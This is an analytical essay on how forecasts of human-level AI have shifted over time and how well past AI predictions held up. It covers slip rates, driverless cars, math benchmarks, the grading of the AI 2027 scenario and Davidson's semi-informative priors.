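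By 2022 Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040, a slip rate of about −6.5 from her original model, but she still gave only a 15 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to the model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox recalculated Davidson's version using growth rates measured through 2025 and got 2030.

### The AI Futures Project changes direction

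The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both ways within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's model from that spring did. Much of the delay came from revising the model to assume that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The forecasters had mainly changed their assumptions, whereas a program office announces a delay like this when its work has fallen behind.

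About three months later, an update moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both slip rates were about −6. The dates became slightly earlier again in August 2026. That may partly reflect the new condition that no one deliberately slows development, which would make the dates earlier even if the group had learned nothing new about AI.

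The next change was larger. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, the group's median was 2027. That is a shift of at least a year earlier in under three months, or a slip rate of −4 or below. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

### Other forecasters

In 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and he repeated that date in March 2024, a slip rate of 0 over 25 years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but by 2023 he thought it might take 20 or less. Convergence Analysis reports that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, shortened his estimate from "decades to centuries" to between five and 20 years.

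People who expected a long wait have also moved their forecasts earlier. In November 2023, Ege Erdil's median forecast for automating nearly all remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. That is a slip rate of about −8, and the true movement may be larger because the newer milestone is probably harder. Patel, a podcaster, also announced a change of mind that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's two forecasts don't give a usable slip rate because they describe different milestones and the first has no exact date.

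FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 people and groups who have published more than one dated forecast. Most moved their predicted dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved theirs later, and only one, Benjamin Todd, moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

| Series | Dates | Slip rate | What else changed |
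|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1967–1970 | 1997 to 1978 at the latest | About −6 | Looser wording in 1967 |
| Public predictions, before and after 2000 | Similar waits | Near 1 | Different people |
| Researcher surveys, 2012–13 to 2016 | 2040 to 2061 | About 6 | Harder milestone, different people |
| Researcher surveys, 2016–2022 | 2061 to 2060 | −0.2 | Different people |
| Researcher surveys, 2022–2023 | 2060 to 2047 | About −11 | Larger sample |
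| Metaculus, 2023–2024 | 2041 to 2031 | −10 | Probably nothing |
| Metaculus, 2024–2026 | 2031 to 2033 | Slightly above 1 | Possibly the question |
| Cotra, 2020–2022 | 2053 to 2040 | About −6.5 | From a model's median to a personal one |
| Kurzweil, 1999–2024 | 2029 both times | 0 | Nothing |
| Erdil, 2023–2026 | 2063 to 2040 | About −8 | Probably a harder milestone |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder, early 2026 | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | About −6 | Nothing |
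| Kokotajlo, Superhuman AI Researcher, August–November 2026 | Start of 2029 to 2027 | −4 or below | Nothing |

### Is the movement evidence about AI?

A fusion-style slip rate near 1 appears mostly in the old public predictions and briefly on Metaculus. Since 2022, predicted dates have more often moved earlier, which is a negative slip rate. This can happen because AI is progressing faster or because forecasters are listening to one another. Convergence Analysis warns about *information cascades*, in which people adopt a view because others hold it and then seem to confirm it.

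The change in the biological anchors model's predicted date is good evidence about AI. It came from replacing an estimated growth rate with a measured one, and the measurement did not depend on anyone's opinion about AGI.

Kokotajlo's change in early 2026 was based partly on new data and partly on judgment. Both parts concerned AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, and new data led Kokotajlo to shorten that to four months. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years of work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed so impressive.

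By a rough calculation, about three-quarters of the change came from the faster doubling time and a quarter from the lower requirement, which rested on Kokotajlo's impression of one model. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put the horizon at 1.5 hours for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes about 12 doublings, or 5.5 years at the old rate and four at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens this by about another six months. The real forecasting model is more complicated, and part of the faster doubling came from a new version of METR's measurement, so faster progress accounts for somewhat less than three-quarters of the change.

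The cause of the jump in the 2023 survey is harder to identify. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicized open letters about AI risk had all come out since the previous survey, so researchers had seen both better AI and more alarm about it. Grace and colleagues still found a very wide range of answers, and more than half of the respondents who were asked thought they disagreed at least moderately with the typical AI researcher. If researchers had mainly been copying one another, their answers should have been closer together.

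Several extrapolations in the AI Futures Project's November update put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 or 2028, but they are not fully independent. Most use METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, Anthropic's own figures or what AI staff say about their own productivity. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. If that estimate is too high, several of the extrapolations will be wrong for the same reason.

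Repeated moves in one direction can also mean that forecasters are reacting too slowly. FutureSearch points out that people who update properly shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next, since they could make the change immediately. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of experts it reviewed had moved its forecasts earlier in recent years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that nearly all of them had expected slower progress than occurred, which would make at least some of the movement a justified correction.

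Seeing all these dates move earlier is not necessarily a reason to keep moving one's own. If Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third forecaster all move a year earlier after reading the same METR report, a reader who has also read it learns little more from their agreement. Adjusting once for the report and again for each forecaster would count the same evidence four times.

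## Have AI milestones arrived later or earlier than predicted?

It is too early to grade most of the recent forecasts of human-level AI. Even Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put at about 6 percent likely, has a little time left. But many narrower predictions with a date and a test have come due, with mixed results. AI did well on mathematics tests sooner than most forecasters expected, while driverless cars took years longer than their makers promised.

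### Driverless cars

Elon Musk has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas since at least 2013. In October 2016, he expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019, he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

Tesla's ride service began in June 2025, in part of Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat. Musk had allowed about 20 months for a million robotaxis, but Tesla took 74 months to start with a few, an overrun ratio of about 3.7 for a much smaller achievement. By October 2026 the service had covered about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor. The version available to people who buy a Tesla still requires them to supervise it.

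Other carmakers missed their dates too. In 2016 Ford planned to have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service in 2021, but Argo AI, which was developing the system, shut down in 2022. General Motors planned to launch robotaxis in big cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

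However, these dates were for particular companies. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. A 2016 prediction that some company would be selling driverless rides by 2021 would have been correct.

Growth after that was slow, at least at first. By September 2026, Waymo's service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo often opens a new city to a limited group of riders first. San Diego and Tampa, two of the latest, opened to everyone only in October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 per day. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

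The first driverless taxi service arrived roughly when the optimists expected, large services took about five years longer, and no one can yet buy a car that can drive itself anywhere unsupervised. A forecast of "self-driving cars by 2020" could have meant any of the three.

### Radiologists

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said at a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and both deadlines have now passed.

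This was wrong as career advice. In 2025, US hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record. Hinton conceded that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The narrower claim, that AI would read scans better than radiologists, was more accurate. In 2020, researchers at Google reported that their system had outperformed all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms. But radiologists do much more than read one kind of image, including deciding which scans to order and talking to other doctors. Hinton didn't specify whether he meant reading images or the whole job, so it's hard to calculate an overrun ratio for his forecast.

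### Mathematics came early

AI improved at mathematics earlier than forecasters predicted. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best AI to score 12.7 percent by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 percent, about what they had expected for 2025.

A larger tournament the next year brought together 169 people, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four of those 38 questions were about AI tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

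| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four results aren't independent, since the same better language models raised all the scores. A forecaster who was wrong about the general speed of AI would have been wrong on all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the forecast probabilities as if the results were independent gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, which overstates how surprising the set was. The olympiad result was the most surprising of the four.

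The same people expected too much progress on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The forecasters expected progress too early for new industrial plants and too late for software, which is a reason not to apply one correction to every technology.

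Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the existing trend. Those rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen. The group's median forecast did better than most individuals, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

### Forecasts one year ahead

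By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of fast progress, and their forecasts for 2025 were much closer to what happened. Epoch AI graded the answers of the 421 people surveyed that winter. The last column below shows the progress AI made divided by the progress the median respondent expected.

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Actual progress ÷ forecast progress |
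|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
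| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified partly because they knew companies worked hard to improve their scores on it. They underestimated progress on Cybench partly because some thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. Those who expected public concern to rise sharply were mostly thinking of job losses and AI safety.

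The ratios depend on the starting point. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was under way, which raised the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55 to 71.7 percent. If we measure from 71.7 percent, AI made only 0.56 of the expected progress instead of 0.8. The revenue figure also started from an old number, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculated that tripling a current figure of $6.4 billion in a year would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

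Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts the last forecast as an underestimate, but the outcome is weak evidence of a mistake because events with a 30 percent chance should happen fairly often.

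People who expected human-level AI before 2030 made slightly less accurate one-year forecasts than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy over one year therefore seems to be little help in deciding whose long-range date to believe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions also had almost no relation to people's views on long-term risks.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest run of yearly predictions. Each edition ends with predictions for the next 12 months. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The authors grade their own predictions, though they publish their reasons.

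The forecasters think their 23 misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018, for instance, they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. This didn't happen until 2022. But a prediction that something will happen within a year can get the timing wrong only if the event comes late. An event that happens after a week counts as a hit, just like one that happens after 11 months, and nobody records that it came sooner than expected. The misses therefore can't show that AI milestones usually arrive later than predicted.

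The authors deliberately choose unusual events to predict, so a score of 33 out of 69 isn't comparable to guessing coin flips. They did better on products and company behavior (75 percent, with half credit for partial hits) than on research (63 percent), hardware (44 percent) or investment (38 percent).

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusual because its authors published a detailed scenario with numerical predictions and then graded it. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe the method as writing a concrete trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are moving in roughly the predicted direction, and then estimating the pace ratio, which is how fast events are moving compared with the scenario.

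Suppose a scenario predicts that a test score will rise from 40 to 60 over ten months. If the score is 53 after ten months, it has gained 13 of the predicted 20 points, so the pace ratio is 0.65. If the predicted rise is steady, comparing times gives the same ratio, because the scenario predicted a score of 53 after 6.5 months and it actually took ten.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that the leading AI company would be valued at $500 billion in June. OpenAI, valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, reached $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months instead of two or three, or around 0.4 times the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.2 times the predicted pace.

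A short delay can still mean a low ratio of actual to predicted progress if the forecast is recent. In the fall of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put progress about a month behind the scenario. A commenter pointed out that August was only about four months after the scenario's publication, so progress was already running 20 to 25 percent slower than predicted.

The first full grading used results up to the end of 2025 and put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. That figure depends heavily on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. The average of all 15 is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead grouped the predictions by subject and combined the groups, which gave 58 to 66 percent. They didn't want computing power to count for nearly half the result, because they are most uncertain about how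 capable AI becomes with a given amount of it. Their approach seems reasonable, but the same evidence could support any figure from 58 to 84 percent.

Some measures were ahead or on time. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although the authors doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. AI's time horizon on coding tasks advanced at 1.04 times the pace of one of the forecasting model's central trajectories, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the authors' published graph, which contained an error.

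The lowest score, 17 percent, was for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. A post on the blog Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had scored themselves harshly. After the forecast was published, a trial by METR found that early-2025 AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, and the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping when the story began.

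Measured progress depends on the baseline estimate, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the AI Futures Project first estimated that AI made research 1.10 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted 1.22 by the end of the year, but later decided that the true figures were 1.00 in April and 1.12 in December. AI's contribution would have grown by 0.12, as predicted. Measured from the original 1.10, however, it would have grown by only 0.02, or 0.17 of the predicted growth. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it has little firm data on how much AI speeds up research.

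### Why the grade went up

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and got roughly 70 to 90 percent. Kokotajlo used a single figure of 75 percent, and the group now uses the ratio as one way to estimate future dates.

Part of the increase was real, because revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up with it by the spring, at close to the $1 trillion predicted for April 2026. But the authors had also changed what they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget because they had too little data, and they began estimating uplift separately for public and internal AI models.

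Dropping a low score raises an average even if nothing else changes. If three predictions score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, their average is 0.6, and without the first it is 0.8. Dropping the computing predictions may have had the opposite effect, because most of those had been on pace. Removing old predictions is reasonable if the aim is to measure how fast AI is moving now, but the change from 65 to 75 percent doesn't measure how much progress sped up.

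Uplift and public attention still lagged in August. The forecasters call public attention their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor survey question to measure it. This error probably shouldn't change anyone's AI timeline much, because AI doesn't improve more slowly when fewer people are worried about it.

By November, the group's newer estimate put uplift five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift had gone from the worst result to ahead of schedule in nine months, partly because the estimation method changed, so it doesn't deserve much weight in either direction.

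The parts of the AI 2027 scenario without numbers are harder to grade. Its self-assessment rated the account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation," as very accurate, but called mid-2026 "more of a miss." AI 2027 predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort, which apparently hasn't happened. It also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead at the end of 2025 was two months at most.

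Other events came early. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company keeps a powerful new model to itself in January 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws on its own, to about 40 organizations. FutureSearch's forecasters had thought the scenario farfetched, which makes their review more persuasive, but they admit that it's hard to score a story. Readers can always find parallels if they look for them, and the closest match may not be to the right month.

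A pace below 100 percent also doesn't mean that the authors' forecasts were too early, because some of their medians were later than 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. The scenario had a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030, or about 63 months after publication if we take the middle of the year. AI progressing steadily at 37 percent of the scenario's pace (23/63) would reach the milestone on Lifland's median date. By that standard, even the first grading's 65 percent was faster than Lifland expected. The comparison is rough, since Lifland may have expected progress to start quickly and slow down later.

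### How fast a test can fall

Some AI benchmark scores rose quickly in 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve all of its interactive puzzles, but the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best AI agent scored 2.5 percent when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about twice the score of the next-best models it listed.

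The 2022 tournament, the survey about 2025 and *AI 2027* all predate both tests, so they contain no forecasts for them. Lifland and Kokotajlo regretted having no registered predictions for most of the newer benchmarks. Progress on the tests was fast, but without a dated forecast we can't tell whether it came earlier than predicted.

A large error in a score can be a small error in time. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 70 percent in eight months. A forecaster who expects the same rise to start four months later will be 35 points too low at the end. Being four months off would be an excellent result for most weapons programs, even though a 35-point error looks terrible. The same caution applies to the early results on MATH, although Steinhardt's forecasters were off by about three years, which is a large error by any standard.

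### Are tests early and uses late?

These cases suggest that AI passes tests sooner than people predict but becomes useful later. Epoch AI's review quotes Dwarkesh Patel making a similar point, that AI gets impressive as quickly as people with short timelines expect but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines expect. The olympiad and driverless cars fit this pattern well.

AI revenue in 2025 was almost twice the forecast and ahead of what *AI 2027* predicted. It was the largest underestimate in the 2025 survey, even though the respondents were already more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else. Revenue is some evidence of use, since companies and individuals pay for AI because they use it or hope to.

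Whether AI revenue arrived earlier than predicted depends on the forecaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, sketched AI revenue reaching a rate of about $100 billion a year by around mid-2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found revenue well behind that, at $60 billion on the most generous count. In the discussion on Second Thoughts, Steve Newman called current revenue extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for AI as capable as the benchmarks suggest. If he is right, AI use is lagging behind test scores even though revenue has beaten some forecasts.

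There are exceptions on the other side too. Progress on the SWE-bench Verified test came later than both the survey and *AI 2027* predicted. OpenAI reports that it met its September 2026 goal for an automated research intern, which is a practical use. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was wrong in both directions about events outside the laboratory. Astral Codex Ten notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when Kokotajlo had expected mid-2024, while a predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. AI also beat people at the negotiating game Diplomacy in late 2022, when the scenario had predicted 2025.

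Grouping the cases by how reliable the AI has to be before anyone can use it explains more of them. A programmer can use an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, as long as checking its work is quicker than writing the code. A driverless taxi has to be safe from its first public ride, and regulators have to agree that it is. The Remote Labor Index falls somewhere in between because it is a test made from real paid work, and its scores rose about as fast as those on any puzzle test. This explanation came after the results, though, so it needs to be tested on new cases before anyone relies on it.

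### Which predictions people collect

Famous failed predictions are poor evidence of how often predictions fail. People keep lists of Musk's dates because he missed them. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions, and half give dates that turn out too early and half give dates that turn out too late. If someone compiling a list of embarrassing forecasts remembers 40 of the too-early predictions and five of the too-late ones, 89 percent of the list will be predictions whose dates were too early.

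Late arrivals are also easier to remember. Musk's million robotaxis had still not arrived in 2021, 2022 or any year since, so journalists could report the delay again each year. When AI beats a forecast, it is news for a day. People who think a technology is far away may never give a date, and a prediction like "not for a very long time" can't be counted as a missed deadline.

Grading long-range forecasts before they come due creates the opposite bias. Suppose that in 2022 experts predicted ten milestones for 2030, and five arrive in 2025 and five in 2035. A reviewer in 2026 will find five early arrivals and no late ones, and may conclude that experts are always too cautious. Reviewers can avoid this bias by choosing the questions in advance and grading each one on a fixed date, whatever the outcome.

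The 2022 tournament and the survey about 2025 come closest to meeting that standard. Progress on their AI tests was much faster than expected in the tournament and close to or somewhat faster than expected in the survey, with SWE-bench Verified the one clear exception. Neither included driverless cars or radiologists, and their questions leaned toward benchmarks because they are easy to grade. Asterisk's older set of achievements, which also wasn't a list of failures, was split evenly between early and late.

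## When does a countdown begin?

Nobody at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 promised human-level AI by a particular year. The seventy years that researchers have spent working toward it since then are therefore not a delay, although people sometimes describe human-level AI as badly overdue because of them.

Measuring a delay requires a promised end date, and calculating an overrun ratio also requires a start date. One famous deadline from AI's early years comes from Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years. If the countdown began with the forecast, the overrun ratio is at least 3 (61 years against 20). If it began with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the ratio is at least 2.4 (70 years against 29).

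### One telescope, four starting dates

The countdown for a large program can start at the first idea, the first funding, the formal start of the program, or the review at which the sponsor confirms the plan. GAO measures weapons' cycle time from program start, while NASA sets its baselines at the confirmation review. The Webb telescope passed through most of these stages, and how late it was depends on which one is used.

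| Starting point | Launch date expected then | Planned duration | Actual duration | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, astronomers meet to discuss a successor to Hubble | None | None | 32 years | None |
| 1997, early funded studies | 2007 | 10 years | 24 years | 2.4 |
| July 2008, confirmation review | June 2014 | 5.9 years | 13.4 years | 2.3 |
| September 2011, new baseline | October 2018 | 7.1 years | 10.3 years | 1.45 |

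Companies that build power stations and gas plants usually count from the *final investment decision*, when the owners commit the money for construction. By then a project may already have slipped a long way. In 2007 the head of British operations at the French company EDF said that a new nuclear station would be supplying power by Christmas 2017. When EDF made its final investment decision on the station, Hinkley Point C, in 2016, it expected the first reactor to run in 2025. In January 2024 it expected 2029 at the earliest. The overrun ratio is at least 1.4 counting from the investment decision and at least 2.2 counting from the 2007 statement.

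### How ready is the technology?

Two programs can both be at "program start" even though one has a working prototype and the other only an idea. Engineers describe the difference with *technology readiness levels*, a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s and now runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 3, they have shown in a laboratory that the idea can work. At level 6, a prototype works in conditions like those it will face, and at level 7 it works in the real setting. At level 9, the finished system has done its job in actual use.

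GAO advises the Pentagon to have mature technology before it starts developing a product. The Pentagon has a rapid pathway for programs that are supposed to finish within five years, and 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. Nine programs that started with several immature technologies made only limited progress in maturing them.

A five-year plan for one of these programs covers both finding out whether the technology works and building the weapon. Managers can estimate from past experience how long the second step will take, but they have much less to go on for the first. The count of 18 is evidence of a risky practice, but it doesn't show how much later those programs ran than the other 22. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that programs should either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

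Nobody can give AGI a readiness level in the same way, because researchers don't agree on what its parts are. Chips and training software are already at level 9, but people disagree mainly about whether they are enough.

### Manhattan, Apollo and the Orient Express

Two programs had short countdowns after long periods without much direction. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but nobody knew of an element that could sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. American work on a bomb stayed small for almost three more years.

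In March 1942, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be ready in 1944. The Army set up the Manhattan Project that August and tested a bomb on July 16, 1945. If we count from Bush's forecast and take the end of 1944 as the forecast date, the work took 40 months instead of 34, an overrun ratio of about 1.2. The test came 12 years after Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction, six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and just under three years after the project started.

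The mathematics of spaceflight dates from 1903, and Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fueled rocket in 1926. In 1959, NASA's long-range plan still put a Moon landing sometime after 1970. On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing before the decade was out. Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, after 98 of the 103 months available, a ratio of 0.95. The program met its date even though a fire killed three astronauts in 1967 and stopped crewed flights for about 20 months.

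By 1961, engineers already understood the physics of getting to the Moon and were developing the big rocket engine that Apollo would use. NASA's annual spending then rose about eightfold in five years.

President Reagan's "Orient Express" program had funding and a target date but lacked the technology it needed. In February 1986, Reagan announced research on an aircraft that could, by the end of the next decade, take off from a runway and fly into orbit or to Tokyo in two hours. The aircraft needed a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound, and no aircraft had flown on one. The government ended the program in the mid-1990s without a flight. In 2004, a small unmanned NASA aircraft flew on a scramjet for about ten seconds.

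A countdown can work even when the technology is immature. When Bush gave Roosevelt a date, nobody had produced a chain reaction, and nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work on an industrial scale. The Manhattan Project paid for several methods at once, so the failure of one couldn't stop it. This was extremely expensive, and few programs can afford it.

### Fifty years away in 1901

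In 1901, after a disappointing season of glider tests, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made the first powered flights on December 17, 1903. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, uses the remark to argue that a technology can look just as distant a year before it arrives as it did decades earlier, because at both points researchers don't yet know how to solve the problem. He also cites Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 thought a chain reaction in uranium was only about 10 percent likely, and in 1942 led the team that produced one.

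One objection is that these examples are selected, just as lists of failed predictions are. We remember Wright's remark because he was wrong and later became famous, and people rarely retell cases where an expert said "fifty years" and was right. Optimists were wrong about flight too. In 1898 the War Department gave Samuel Langley $50,000 to build a piloted aircraft, which crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew.

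Even so, two cases are enough to show that an expert on the verge of success can be badly wrong about the date. They are a reason not to rule out an early arrival just because experts can't see how it would happen. They don't make an early arrival likely, because a technology that really is far off would also look that way to experts.

Wright's case also suggests that someone who keeps checking may be able to recognize the last stage. Late in 1901, the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured lift for themselves, and their 1902 glider flew under good control. More than a year before the first powered flight, anyone who knew about that glider had reason to shorten the fifty-year forecast considerably.

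### Seventy failures or fourteen?

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates when AGI might arrive while deliberately ignoring how good AI has become. The estimate is based almost entirely on how much effort researchers have put in, their lack of success so far, and how long comparable achievements took.

In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial that might have produced AGI. Let p be the *first-trial probability*, the chance a sensible person would have given the first year of work. If the first n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

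1/(n + 1/p)

If p is 1/100, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 150 after 50 failures and 1 in 200 after 100. After n failures, the chance that the next m trials all fail is (n + 1/p − 1)/(n + m + 1/p − 1).

Laplace's rule of succession is the case where p is 1/2. Davidson rejects it because it implies a 91 percent chance that researchers would have built AGI within ten years of Dartmouth. Davidson's central value for p is 1/300, which implies a 25 percent chance in the first century of work. Davidson bases this value on several reference classes, including 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, with a median time of 75 years, and famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had been resolving at about 1 in 170 per year. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could choose a value three times higher or lower.

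The model requires a starting year for its count, and Davidson mainly uses 1956. Another candidate is 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current AI boom. By the end of 2026, the number of failures will be 70 if the count starts in 1956, but only 14 if it starts in 2012.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2027, 1956 start | Chance in 2027, 2012 start | Chance by end of 2036, 1956 start | Chance by end of 2036, 2012 start |
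|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 0.32% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 0.88% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 6.3% | 12% | 40% |

The starting year makes a large difference only in the last row. With p at 1/300, the formula adds either 70 or 14 to 300, so the starting year hardly matters. Someone who expected AGI to be very hard from the beginning learns little from 70 years without it, because the estimated annual chance falls only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, a drop of less than a fifth.

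Davidson also tries starting the count in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work. If every year since then counts as a full trial, the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated from 2020, falls from 4.2 to 0.22 percent. But technology advanced very slowly in ancient times, so Davidson also tries weighting each year by technological progress. The seven millennia before 1956 then amount to only 139 trials, and the estimate rises to 3.1 percent.

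The long wait for AGI since the Dartmouth workshop is a poor argument for moving AI forecasts later. In Davidson's framework, a probability below about 5 percent for AGI by 2036 comes mainly from assuming, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Counting computing power instead of years

Years may be the wrong thing to count, since researchers do much more in some years than in others. In another version of the model, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. This definition raises Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from about 4 percent to 15 percent. Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 while still counting years raises it only to about 5 percent.

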